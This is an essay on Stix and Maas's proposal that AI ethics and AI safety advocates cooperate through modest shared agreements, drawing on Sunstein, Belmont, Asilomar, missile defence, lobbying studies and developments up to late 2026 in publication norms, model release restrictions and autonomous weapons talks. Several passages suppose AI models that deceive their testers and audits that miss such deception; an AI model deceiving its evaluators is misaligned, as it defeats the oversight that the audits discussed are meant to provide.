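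The camps' disagreements over some forecasts are easier to resolve than a dispute about what we owe to future generations, because those forecasts can be checked by a certain date. Lifland and his colleagues, for example, expect AI to have become more valuable to AI companies than their human researchers by the end of 2027, and we should know by then whether they were right. But a person who takes that forecast seriously can't wait for the answer, because by then it may be too late to pass a law.

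Stix and Maas expect four benefits from joint work: less public confusion, integrated proposals for policymakers, rules that last longer, and a better response to problems that recur in different fields.

The claim about lasting rules is the most interesting because the disagreement helps make the rules last. The civil rights lawyer won't support a law that makes sense only if machines are about to outthink people, and the safety researcher won't support one that becomes useless if they do, so they can agree only on rules that work in either case. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, would cover both a faulty hiring program in 2021 and whatever companies are selling in 2031.

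Joint work might also help regulators because similar problems turn up in content moderation, health care and the military. For example, a nurse and a soldier may both trust a program's advice too readily, and a regulator who has dealt with this in hospitals could help the military do the same. It is less clear why the two camps have to cooperate for the regulator to share that experience.

Joint advocacy might not reduce public confusion. If two camps testify for the same bill but describe different dangers, they may leave people more puzzled than before, unless they give only the modest reason they share. On integrated proposals, Stix and Maas hope policymakers will regard the two camps as an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge and policy goals give it influence with governments. But the camps disagree about what counts as evidence, so they lack much of this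 shared knowledge and could offer a legislator a joint proposal without being able to agree on how to explain the problem.

### How advocates differ from judges

Sunstein's case for modest reasons depends heavily on the fact that judges must decide a case even if they can't agree on a theory. Advocacy groups have no such duty, and if they can't agree, they don't have to sign a joint letter. In Stix and Maas's version, urgency replaces the duty to decide as the reason to agree without a shared theory. But a judge's duty holds whatever she thinks of the case, while Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may not find AI policy so urgent.

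Judges on the same court also sit together for years. A judge who signs a colleague's modest opinion this month can expect similar restraint from that colleague next month, and will notice if it is missing. Coalitions for a bill, by contrast, often dissolve once the bill passes or fails. Some people in AI policy meet at the same hearings and workshops every year and could develop a similar habit of restraint, but they have no obligation to keep attending.

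Precedent gives judges shared starting points. Advocates had far fewer in 2021, when few laws dealt specifically with AI. They could borrow from other fields, and the principle that a company should not be the only judge of its own product owes a good deal to the rules for medicines and aircraft. But advocates can abandon earlier agreements they regret. Backing the audit law does not commit the lawyer to anything when the next bill comes up. This makes it easy for the camps to agree but hard for them to build on their agreements.

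The camps also compete for grants, staff and airtime, whereas an American federal judge keeps his salary however popular his colleagues' opinions become. Policymakers' attention is to some extent a "zero-sum good", though Stix and Maas warned against treating it as one, because a committee with time for two hearings on AI can't hold five. If newspapers report the campaign for audits as a response to extinction risk, the safety camp may gain donors while the ethics camp has spent its time publicising a rival.

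Another reason for American federal judges to be modest is that they are unelected. A judge who writes her moral theory into the law imposes it on people who never had a chance to vote on it. Advocates are also unelected, but they can only try to persuade, so they don't need a mandate to argue from first principles.

In 1995 Sunstein treated large moral and political theories as a proper subject for democratic debate, and he wanted judges to leave them mostly to citizens and their representatives. It is hard to see how the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes could have succeeded without such theories. An advocate who sets aside her general account of what is wrong with AI may therefore be neglecting a part of political debate that courts can't provide.

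But Sunstein also saw a place for incompletely theorized agreements in democratic politics, as with the law on endangered species. Advocates can act on both of his points, because changing minds and passing a bill are different tasks. The safety researcher can write a book about the loss of human control and then tell a committee only that companies shouldn't assess their own systems. But he can't keep the two audiences apart, and members of the lawyer's organisation may read the book and ask why she is working with him. A judge can avoid this problem by leaving a controversial philosophy out of his opinions, but an advocate's philosophy is often why people support her organisation.

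### Disagreement about facts

Sunstein's cases mostly involve disagreements about values, while the AI camps also disagree about what is likely to happen. Stix and Maas extend the idea to this second kind of disagreement. They write that incompletely theorized agreements suit "pervasive scientific uncertainty" as much as ethical questions, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle the matter.

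Some of Sunstein's examples support extending the idea to AI advocacy. The sentencing commissioners did not know how many crimes a longer sentence prevents, and whether a rare plant will yield a medicine is a question of fact. But the plant's defenders could all be right, because the plant might be both medically useful and important to its ecosystem. The audit law is similar up to a point. A model can both discriminate against tenants and deceive its testers, so the lawyer and the safety researcher need not contradict each other. They differ mainly over how likely and how serious each problem is.

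These differences start to matter when somebody drafts the law. An auditor might be able to test a model for racial bias in two weeks, but need months and access to its internal workings to look for deception. Whether the extra months are justified depends on how likely deception is, a question the camps agreed to leave open.

New evidence can also suddenly break up an agreement of this kind, even though a single study seldom changes people's values. If a study convinced the safety researcher that no existing test can detect deception, he might lose his reason for supporting the law while the lawyer kept hers.

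### Human rights and medical research

Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements that incompletely theorized agreements made possible. They want agreement on concrete policies, and they warn that agreement on vague principles alone might do more harm than good. The Declaration is an awkward precedent for that purpose because it settled general rights rather than specific policies, and it is not much evidence that people who sign the same text can agree on what to do next. Governments took until 1966 to turn it into binding treaties, and they wrote two because they could not agree to handle civil and political rights in the same way as economic and social ones. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 and has never ratified the other.

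A closer parallel is the American commission behind the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. Congress created the commission in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, ethicists and the civil rights leader Dorothy Height. Albert Jonsen, one of the members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to the commission, wrote in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed when they discussed the principles behind their judgments.

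The commission's advice on children shows how this could work. It accepted that researchers may take a little blood from a healthy child for a study that won't help her, provided that the risk is minimal, her parents give permission, and she agrees if she is old enough. Members who cared most about medical progress and members who cared most about the authority of parents could both accept this.

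Congress had also told the commission to identify the basic principles of research ethics. In the Belmont Report, published in 1979, the members agreed on three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted much of the report, later disputed Jonsen and Toulmin's account, arguing that the transcripts show members moving back and forth between principles and cases. Jonsen and Toulmin had a thesis to defend, since their book argues for reasoning from particular cases. Still, both accounts could be largely true, because people can agree that justice matters while disagreeing about what it is.

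The commission is better evidence for official panels than for voluntary coalitions. Its members met month after month and had to report, with only four months for their first subject, research on fetuses. The responsible government department had to respond publicly to their recommendations. An official panel like the one Stix coordinated for the European Commission has some of these advantages, but two advocacy groups deciding whether to sign a joint letter have almost none.

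### Health policy

Jennifer Prah Ruger brought Sunstein's idea into health policy in her Harvard dissertation, *Aristotelian Justice and Health Policy* (1998). She combined it with the capability approach, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. Health has several parts, such as a long life and freedom from pain, and people rank them differently. Ruger argued that policymakers can manage with an incomplete ranking, which orders some options and leaves others uncompared, and that people can agree on such a ranking for different reasons.

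If one vaccination programme prevents more deaths and more disability than another for the same money, everyone who cares about either can prefer it, whatever weight they give to each. But if one prevents more deaths and the other more disability, people who weigh the two differently may disagree. Similarly, both camps can prefer the audit law to no law, but they may disagree over how to divide the auditor's hours between bias and deception.

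Ruger's case was philosophical, but whether people who disagree about principles actually agree about policies is an empirical question. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* that empirical researchers had not explored it. They came to the problem through their work on expensive drugs that briefly extend dying patients' lives. When they surveyed the public, respondents split about evenly between two main views, and roughly 10% held a third. The most common view took no account of the limited budget, so the researchers were reluctant to recommend a policy based only on which view had the most support.

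Baker and colleagues proposed questioning the same people at three levels. Respondents would rank statements of principle, choose among policies such as a separate fund for cancer drugs, and then decide which group of patients to treat when the budget won't cover everyone. Researchers could then see whether people with different principles chose the same policy, and whether they still agreed once some patients had to go without treatment. They illustrated the method with invented results, so their paper shows how to test Sunstein's idea but not whether it is right. Researchers could run much the same test on the two AI camps, with the auditor's limited hours in place of the health budget.

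Matose (2025), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreement and Accommodated Disagreement in the Surrogate Wars*, applies Ruger's version of the idea to disputes in which doctors want to end life support and the patient's relatives want to continue it. Both sides want what is best for the patient, and Matose thinks they could build on this by agreeing on goals such as the relief of suffering. But they would still disagree about the particular case, so their agreement on a general principle would be of limited help in deciding whether to switch off a ventilator.

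Matose is more worried about who has the final say. Under Texas law and the policy of Boston Children's Hospital, doctors can ultimately withdraw treatment over the family's objection. Doctors seem to do this rarely, if ever, but the family still negotiates with someone who can overrule them. Matose therefore wants relatives to have a right to dissent that doctors can't override on their own.

Judges on the same court have equal votes, so this problem hardly arises among them. The AI camps have no votes, and one may have far more money than the other. Either camp can withdraw its support from a bill, which makes their agreements less stable than a court's. But being able to withdraw also gives the poorer camp some protection against having to sign whatever the richer one drafts, provided it can afford to campaign alone.

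## Whether a united front gains more influence

A camp that is able to campaign alone has to judge how much influence it would gain by joining the other camp. Stix and Maas assume that a united front gains much more, and cite three cases from earlier technologies as evidence. In one, experts on nanotechnology quarrelled in public and, on their reading, wasted a chance to influence policy. In the other two, one involving biologists and the other nuclear strategists, the experts worked together and got much of what they wanted.

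The cases support the proposal only if the people who worked together had different underlying reasons. If they already shared a theory, their success is only evidence that people who share a theory work well together.

### Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought such machines were impossible. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them, in which Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of scaring children.

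Stix and Maas say that this quarrel cemented a caricature of the field, and that a divided community missed an opportunity to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. But politicians were already involved. In the same week, President George W. Bush signed an Act that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years and required a study of how to develop the technology responsibly. Although the field got its funding, Drexler does seem to have lost influence. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of his subject, molecular manufacturing, but the final Act required one on molecular self-assembly, a much more conventional topic in chemistry.

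It is also unclear how much the experts' disagreement was to blame. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, whom Stix and Maas quote, emphasise the role of the publications that staged the debate and write that the controversy "influenced policy and scientific research agendas". Drexler and Smalley were arguing about whether a machine could exist and never tried to agree on a policy while leaving that question open, so we can't tell what such an agreement would have achieved.

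The second case began in 1974, when a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, but to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their advice into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

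The organisers of Asilomar limited its agenda to biohazards, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Stix and Maas, who present the conference as a success for collaboration, nevertheless write that both biohazards and the ethics of reshaping life brought the scientists together. Historians disagree about whether the narrow agenda was wise. Defenders of the conference say the limits let people reach agreement in less than four days. Critics say the scientists defined the problem as laboratory safety to stay in charge of it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy in private.

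The organisers' approach looks a little like Sunstein's, since they set aside a deep question and settled a practical one. The participants didn't all agree. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the request for a pause but opposed restrictions by the time of the conference. But most of them worked in the same field, accepted the same kinds of evidence and wanted to get back to their laboratories. The organisers avoided an argument about ethics largely by not inviting the people who would have raised ethical objections. The AI equivalent would be a meeting where safety researchers agreed on testing standards without the civil rights lawyer.

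The biologists also had an advantage over AI advocates because they could stop the experiments themselves. When Congress considered binding laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The AI camps mostly want new laws, and passing a law is harder than blocking one.

### Missile defence and epistemic communities

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Several American scientists and strategists argued that these systems would make both countries less safe. If one side could stop some of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis either might be tempted to strike first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, came to accept this argument and tried to persuade the Soviet premier of it in 1967. Five years later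 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two ABM sites.

Stix and Maas credit the experts with preparing the way for the treaty by agreeing closely on policy goals, framing the public debate in ethical terms, and cultivating links with American officials and Soviet scientists. This account comes from Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which traces how ideas developed by American experts became the basis for negotiation with the Soviets.

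Of the three cases, this one best supports the proposal, though historians dispute how much the ideas mattered. The interceptors were expensive, and decoys could probably fool them. Residents of several American suburbs protested plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over President Nixon's version of the system, and Nixon valued it partly as something to trade away. The experts supplied arguments to the system's opponents in Congress, so the experts' influence is hard to separate from these other pressures.

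Adler explained the experts' success by calling them an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of the journal issue in which Adler's study appeared, defined this as a network of recognised experts who share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help;
3. standards for judging evidence;
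4. a common policy project.

Haas thought such a network gains influence because governments often don't understand technical problems well enough to know what they want. Officials ask the experts for advice, some of the experts get posts in government, and their way of seeing the problem becomes part of how agencies work.

The two AI camps can share a policy project, such as the audit law, but they share much less of the other three features. They therefore fall well short of the epistemic community that Stix and Maas hope policymakers will see in them. One of the studies Haas introduced, about economists who planned the post-war economy, suggests that experts could agree so broadly only on subjects removed from the main political fights, and AI is hardly such a subject.

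Adler's community was less uniform than Haas's definition suggests. Adler described it as several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Some opponents of missile defence hoped to abolish nuclear weapons, while others wanted to keep them and make war less likely. They could oppose the interceptors together, much as the lawyer and the safety researcher can support an audit. But most of them also accepted roughly the same theory of how an arms race works, so they shared much more than a modest reason for their position. Perhaps the AI camps could form a weaker community of this type. Cross (2013) argues in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* that epistemic communities vary in influence, and that researchers should look at their internal dynamics to see why.

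Three cases chosen to illustrate a claim can't establish it as a rule. A fair test would also look for united experts who failed and divided experts who succeeded. Stix and Maas mention a possible example of united experts failing in passing. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of it, but the 1946 Baruch Plan to establish such control failed. Nanotechnology, which received billions in new funding, could be an example of divided experts succeeding.

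### Comparing many coalitions

Political scientists have come closer to a fair test by comparing large numbers of lobbying campaigns. They mostly look at whether a coalition is diverse, meaning that it contains different kinds of organisation or interest. This measure doesn't capture whether members have different deeper reasons for agreeing. A trade union and a hospital association count as diverse even if they support a bill for the same reason, while two charities with opposed philosophies may count as the same kind of group. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about incompletely theorized agreements.

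In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoff Lorenz describes his study of over 4,700 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die in committee, so he looked at which ones a committee took up. Committees were substantially more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many industries and causes. Having many supporters didn't help, nor did having supporters who gave a lot of money to candidates. Lorenz thinks committee chairs don't want to waste time on a bill that will fail later, and take varied support as a sign that it can survive. The association was stronger when different parties controlled different parts of the government, which is when a bill needs the broadest support.

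*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little. Junk suggests that politicians care more about broad support when many groups are watching, because they worry more about a backlash, and that pressure from rivals gives dissimilar partners a stronger reason to tolerate each other. On issues with little lobbying, the partners still have to negotiate with each other but get less in return.

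Maraam Dwidar studied how coalitions influence the detailed rules that US agencies write after a law passes. Agencies must publish a draft and invite comments, and organisations often sign a comment together. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) summarises her results for nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

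Dwidar measured influence by using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule. As she explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), comments often propose exact wording, and a few words can change what a rule forbids. A comment that quotes the draft could make its signers look influential when the agency has only kept its own words, but when Dwidar removed such quotations from about 225 comments, she got very similar scores. However, her measure doesn't show whether an agency would have chosen the same wording without the comment.

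Unlike Junk, Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence when an issue attracted less attention. Both results could be right, because agencies have to read and answer comments even on an obscure rule, whereas politicians can ignore a coalition that nobody is watching. Dwidar's result is also about coalitions in general, while Junk's is about how much diversity adds to their influence.

Joining a coalition may not be enough to gain influence. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined comments from groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. When these groups advocated for members who were disadvantaged in more than one way, working in a coalition was not in itself associated with more influence, though coalitions with varied members and more money were more influential.

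California's records give a rough idea of how large the advantage of diversity is, because committee staff there list the organisations that write in for or against each bill. Among some 33,000 bills between 1997 and 2018, moving from supporters of a single type to the most varied mix possible was associated with 20–25% higher odds of passage, equivalent to raising an even chance to about 55%. Each extra supporting group was associated with 1–3% higher odds, so the increase for ten more groups was similar. Coalitions that were both very large and very varied gained less than these two increases combined.

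In California, groups representing racial minorities gained less than other groups from being in a large, varied coalition. This disadvantage was no longer clear in coalitions whose members had often taken the same side before. This matters for the ethics camp because a civil rights organisation joining AI safety groups for the first time has no such history with them.

Officials may also see little difference between the two camps. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied over 1,500 regulations that the White House's budget office reviewed before publication. They found that the office was more likely to change a rule when only business groups had lobbied it, but found no such pattern when only public interest groups had. Most organisations in both AI camps are nonprofits that claim to speak for the public. An official might see a letter from the lawyer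 and the safety researcher as one more appeal from public interest groups, and be more impressed if an insurer or a trade union also signed it.

### Would the bill have passed anyway?

All these studies compare coalitions that organisations chose to form, so it is hard to know whether diverse coalitions help bills or form around bills that already have good prospects.

Suppose a legislator drafts a mild version of the audit law that only requires companies to publish a summary of their own tests. Few people object to it, so civil rights groups, safety researchers and some AI companies endorse it, and it passes. A second legislator proposes letting an auditor block a release. Only safety researchers support this bill, and it fails. The diverse coalition succeeded and the narrow one failed, but the contents of the bills could explain both results.

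Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political position of 1,007 bills in Congress and found that moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. Moderate bills are also easier for many kinds of group to support, so moderation may explain part of the success that Lorenz found for diverse coalitions.

Groups also consider their chances of winning when they choose partners. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that members may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its breadth as a sign that it will succeed. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found that ideological affinity and the prominence of an issue are among the main influences on whether groups join forces. The coalitions that political scientists can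 observe are therefore likely to contain groups that already got along fairly well, so findings about them may not apply to camps that distrust each other.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of coalitions. Groups have more reason to look for partners when they expect a hard fight, so coalitions may form most often where the odds are worst. This could explain why the first studies, as *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk 2024) reports, found either no link between coalitions and success or a negative one. Researchers can adjust for a bill's topic or its sponsor's seniority, but they can't observe everything lobbyists knew about its chances.

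Researchers could run a cleaner test by sending legislative staff the same summary of an AI bill, randomly varying whether the listed supporters come from one camp or both, and asking how likely the bill is to advance. This would remove differences between the bills, but it would measure opinions rather than votes.

### Joint and separate campaigns for AI laws

For AI policy, the evidence gives moderate support to a weaker claim than Stix and Maas's. Support from visibly different groups probably helps a contested bill. But the groups may not need to campaign together, because Lorenz counted them as a coalition if they publicly took the same side on a bill, even if they had never spoken to each other, and the California figures work the same way. If the lawyer and the safety researcher each write to the committee in their own words, its chair can still see that the audit law has varied support.

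With separate letters, the two organisations also wouldn't have to negotiate a shared text or explain to their members why they had signed a statement with each other. They could still warn each other before saying anything that would damage the bill. Stix and Maas are right to worry that public quarrels may lead policymakers to dismiss both camps as interest groups, but the camps can campaign separately without quarrelling.

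Separate campaigns might be more informative too. In Dodyk's mathematical model, two groups can each pay to investigate how good a policy is, then decide whether to show the results to a policymaker. If one favourable result is enough to persuade her, groups that lobby separately for their own versions compete for her approval, which pushes them to reveal what they know. A coalition can show her the favourable result and withhold an unfavourable one, and she can't tell whether the missing evidence was bad or nobody gathered it. But if she needs two favourable results, the groups have to pool what they know, and she may end up better informed than if they had worked alone.

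Suppose the lawyer finds that auditors reliably detect racial bias and the safety researcher finds that they usually miss deception. In a joint campaign, they might publicise only the first result because the second could stop the bill from passing. They would gain influence as a united front, but legislators could pass an audit requirement without knowing that it does little about one of the dangers it is meant to address.

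The case for working closely together is stronger when an agency is writing detailed rules. The coalitions Dwidar studied signed the same comments, so her results are about actual joint work. A detailed rule has to specify what an auditor may inspect and how long a test should take, and each camp knows things the other doesn't. The lawyer could explain how landlords use a model, and the researcher could explain what access an auditor would need to its internal workings. If they can agree on the wording, the agency gets a proposal it can copy into the rule.

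If they can't agree, separate comments are likely to be more useful than a joint one that only calls for thorough audits. A camp may also do better alone on a quiet issue where it already has the official's trust, since Junk's results suggest that adding dissimilar partners there could lower its chances. And some legislators will listen to one camp because it is separate from the other. A senator who considers AI safety an industry distraction may still vote for the audit law on the lawyer's evidence about housing, and the bill could lose that vote if the camps sent a joint letter.

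## The four policy areas proposed in 2021 and what became of them

Stix and Maas named four areas where the two camps might want the same policy: norms for publishing AI research, the regulation of military AI, the defence of public debate against disinformation, and the protection of people from manipulation and opaque control. They only sketched these proposals, and none was as specific as the audit law. Governments, companies or campaigners have since acted in every area. There is no evidence that the paper caused any of this, and much of the work began before it appeared. But these developments help test whether the camps' wishes overlap in these areas, and whether the overlap was enough to change policy.

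### Publishing research that others could misuse

Stix and Maas wanted norms that would make researchers think about how their work could be misused before publishing, and take more care over what they release. For example, a good method for cloning voices helps people who have lost their speech, but it also helps fraudsters who phone pensioners and pretend to be their grandchildren. The ethics camp could support these norms because without them criminals and abusers would get new tools to use on vulnerable people. The safety camp could support them because a field used to publishing everything might one day publish an advanced system that nobody can withdraw.

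The largest experiment with such a norm had already begun in February 2020, when NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, told everyone submitting a paper to add a section on its "broader impact", covering possible harms as well as benefits. Someone with a faster method for recognising faces, for example, might have to write that the police could use it to track protesters. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) calls this perhaps the most significant change in how the field handles publication. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the official guidance was limited, though it included a note for theorists who foresaw no effect on society.

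The requirement had few direct consequences. Papers that reviewers flagged for ethical concerns went to a pool of ethics advisers if their technical reviews were strong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions got that far. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise the new section or remove a problematic dataset. Some researchers may have changed a project because they knew they would have to write about its effects, which these numbers would not show. But the organisers had said they would not reject a paper for its statement alone.

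People from both camps were involved. In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, concerned mostly about harms such as lost jobs and lost privacy, proposed that reviewers demand an account of a paper's negative effects. When NeurIPS adopted a similar requirement, several safety researchers helped make it work. Carina Prunkl, who had questioned the near-term and long-term labels with Whittlestone, studied the requirement with Allan Dafoe and the safety researcher Jan Leike, among others. Prunkl, Dafoe and Leike also helped write a guide for people who had to comply with it.

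In 2021, within months of Stix and Maas's paper, a new team of NeurIPS chairs replaced the separate section with a checklist, after surveying authors and consulting other researchers. The checklist covers both social impact and whether anyone could reproduce the results, and NeurIPS rejects papers without it before review. The questions include whether the paper discusses possible harms and whether the researchers have put safeguards on models or data with a high risk of misuse. Researchers can answer "no" and explain why. The conference's 2026 handbook also includes a code of ethics that covers the effects of research on society and the environment.

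The norm has therefore survived in a weaker form, at least for papers submitted to NeurIPS. But the most capable models now come from companies that can release them without submitting a paper anywhere.

### Do company decisions count as a norm?

Some of those companies restrict their releases voluntarily. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to all users. Organisations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. A hospital's security team could apply for Mythos to look for holes in the hospital's network, while Fable might refuse to give an anonymous user the same help.

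This achieves much of what a cautious publishing norm would, but a single company chose the policy and decides who qualifies. A rival could release an equally capable model to everyone without breaking any shared rule. Companies also have not always controlled these decisions. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Anthropic had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives.

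In December 2026, two rival companies announced a decision that looks more like a norm. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not think such research should stop, since laboratories in other countries could make the same discoveries.

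This resembles a much older norm in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details once there is a fix, often after about 90 days. But the companies gave no date for publishing their findings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them completely. Without those details, speculation grew increasingly dire. Someone responsible for a clinic's patient records, for example, had only general advice to move to newer standards.

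It is also unclear what rule the companies were following. Anthropic had recently published other work on theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms, which cryptographers plan to use as a defense against future quantum computers. Perhaps the company withholds only results that would help attackers before defenders can respond. Both camps could accept that rule, but the companies haven't stated it, so nobody can hold them or any other laboratory to it.

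For these reasons, the companies' decisions do not amount to the norm Stix and Maas had in mind, which was meant to guide researchers in general. Neither camp had an announced role in the decision on cryptography. Restricted releases suit a safety researcher who worries about misuse, but they give a few companies control over who gets the strongest tools, which many people in the ethics camp oppose.

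### Autonomous weapons

The camps were already working together on military AI when Stix and Maas wrote their paper. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2013 to press for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stix and Maas cited the institute as an example of this cooperation.

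The camps' reasons differ in roughly the way Sunstein's theory requires. A human rights lawyer may object that a weapon that picks targets from sensor data will mistake civilians for soldiers, perhaps more often if they have dark skin, and that no one will answer for the deaths. A safety researcher may fear that cheap swarms will let small groups kill on a huge scale, or that an arms race will push generals to hand decisions to systems they can't control. Both can agree that a human should decide whether to kill. This is a modest principle by Sunstein's standard because a pacifist and an army officer could each accept it.

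The campaign has won wide support in votes. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject that year, with 152 votes in favour. The next vote, in December 2024, was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

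In November 2025 the vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support may not have fallen as much as these totals suggest, because the 2025 vote was in a General Assembly committee, where some states don't vote. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, noted that in an earlier vote five more states said yes in the full Assembly than in the committee. Podar posted this on the effective altruism forum, and many safety researchers belong to that movement, so at least some people there were following the subject closely.

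States are less united about AI in nuclear weapons than about military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that, on the same day in 2025, the committee passed a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5 and one on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. A safety researcher might well think the nuclear risks are the more important subject.

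None of these resolutions is binding. Governments have held the main talks on a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Since 2023 a group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). All the members accepted a version of the text that month, although the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, as Citizen Digital's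 *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to agree at the convention's review conference in November 2026 to negotiate a protocol, which would be a binding addition to it.

### The November 2026 conference

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Israel was also opposed, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

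The supporters gave up key wording in the draft. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of Lex International, which wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

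As a result, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair of the conference called this a significant step after more than ten years of talks, but campaigners criticized it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate" and Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states thought it enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

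This coalition is the best example of the cooperation that Stix and Maas wanted, and it has lasted more than a decade. It also shows that a coalition's success depends heavily on the rules of the body making the decision. A broad coalition can win a majority in the General Assembly, but under a consensus rule it has to win over Russia and the United States, and a joint statement by human rights lawyers and safety researchers is unlikely to do that. Even so, without the coalition there might have been no draft for the experts to work on.

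Some campaigners now want a treaty outside the convention. The bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are precedents. Supporters negotiated both elsewhere after talks under the convention disappointed them. The United States and Russia joined neither ban.

A treaty without those countries might test the camps' agreement. The human rights lawyer might still value it, because it would protect people in some wars and stigmatize the weapons. A safety researcher whose main fear is an arms race between the leading AI powers would get much less from it and might prefer a weaker agreement that those powers would sign.

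### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried a different way to limit military uses of AI, asking the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can cause a supplier to lose its government business.

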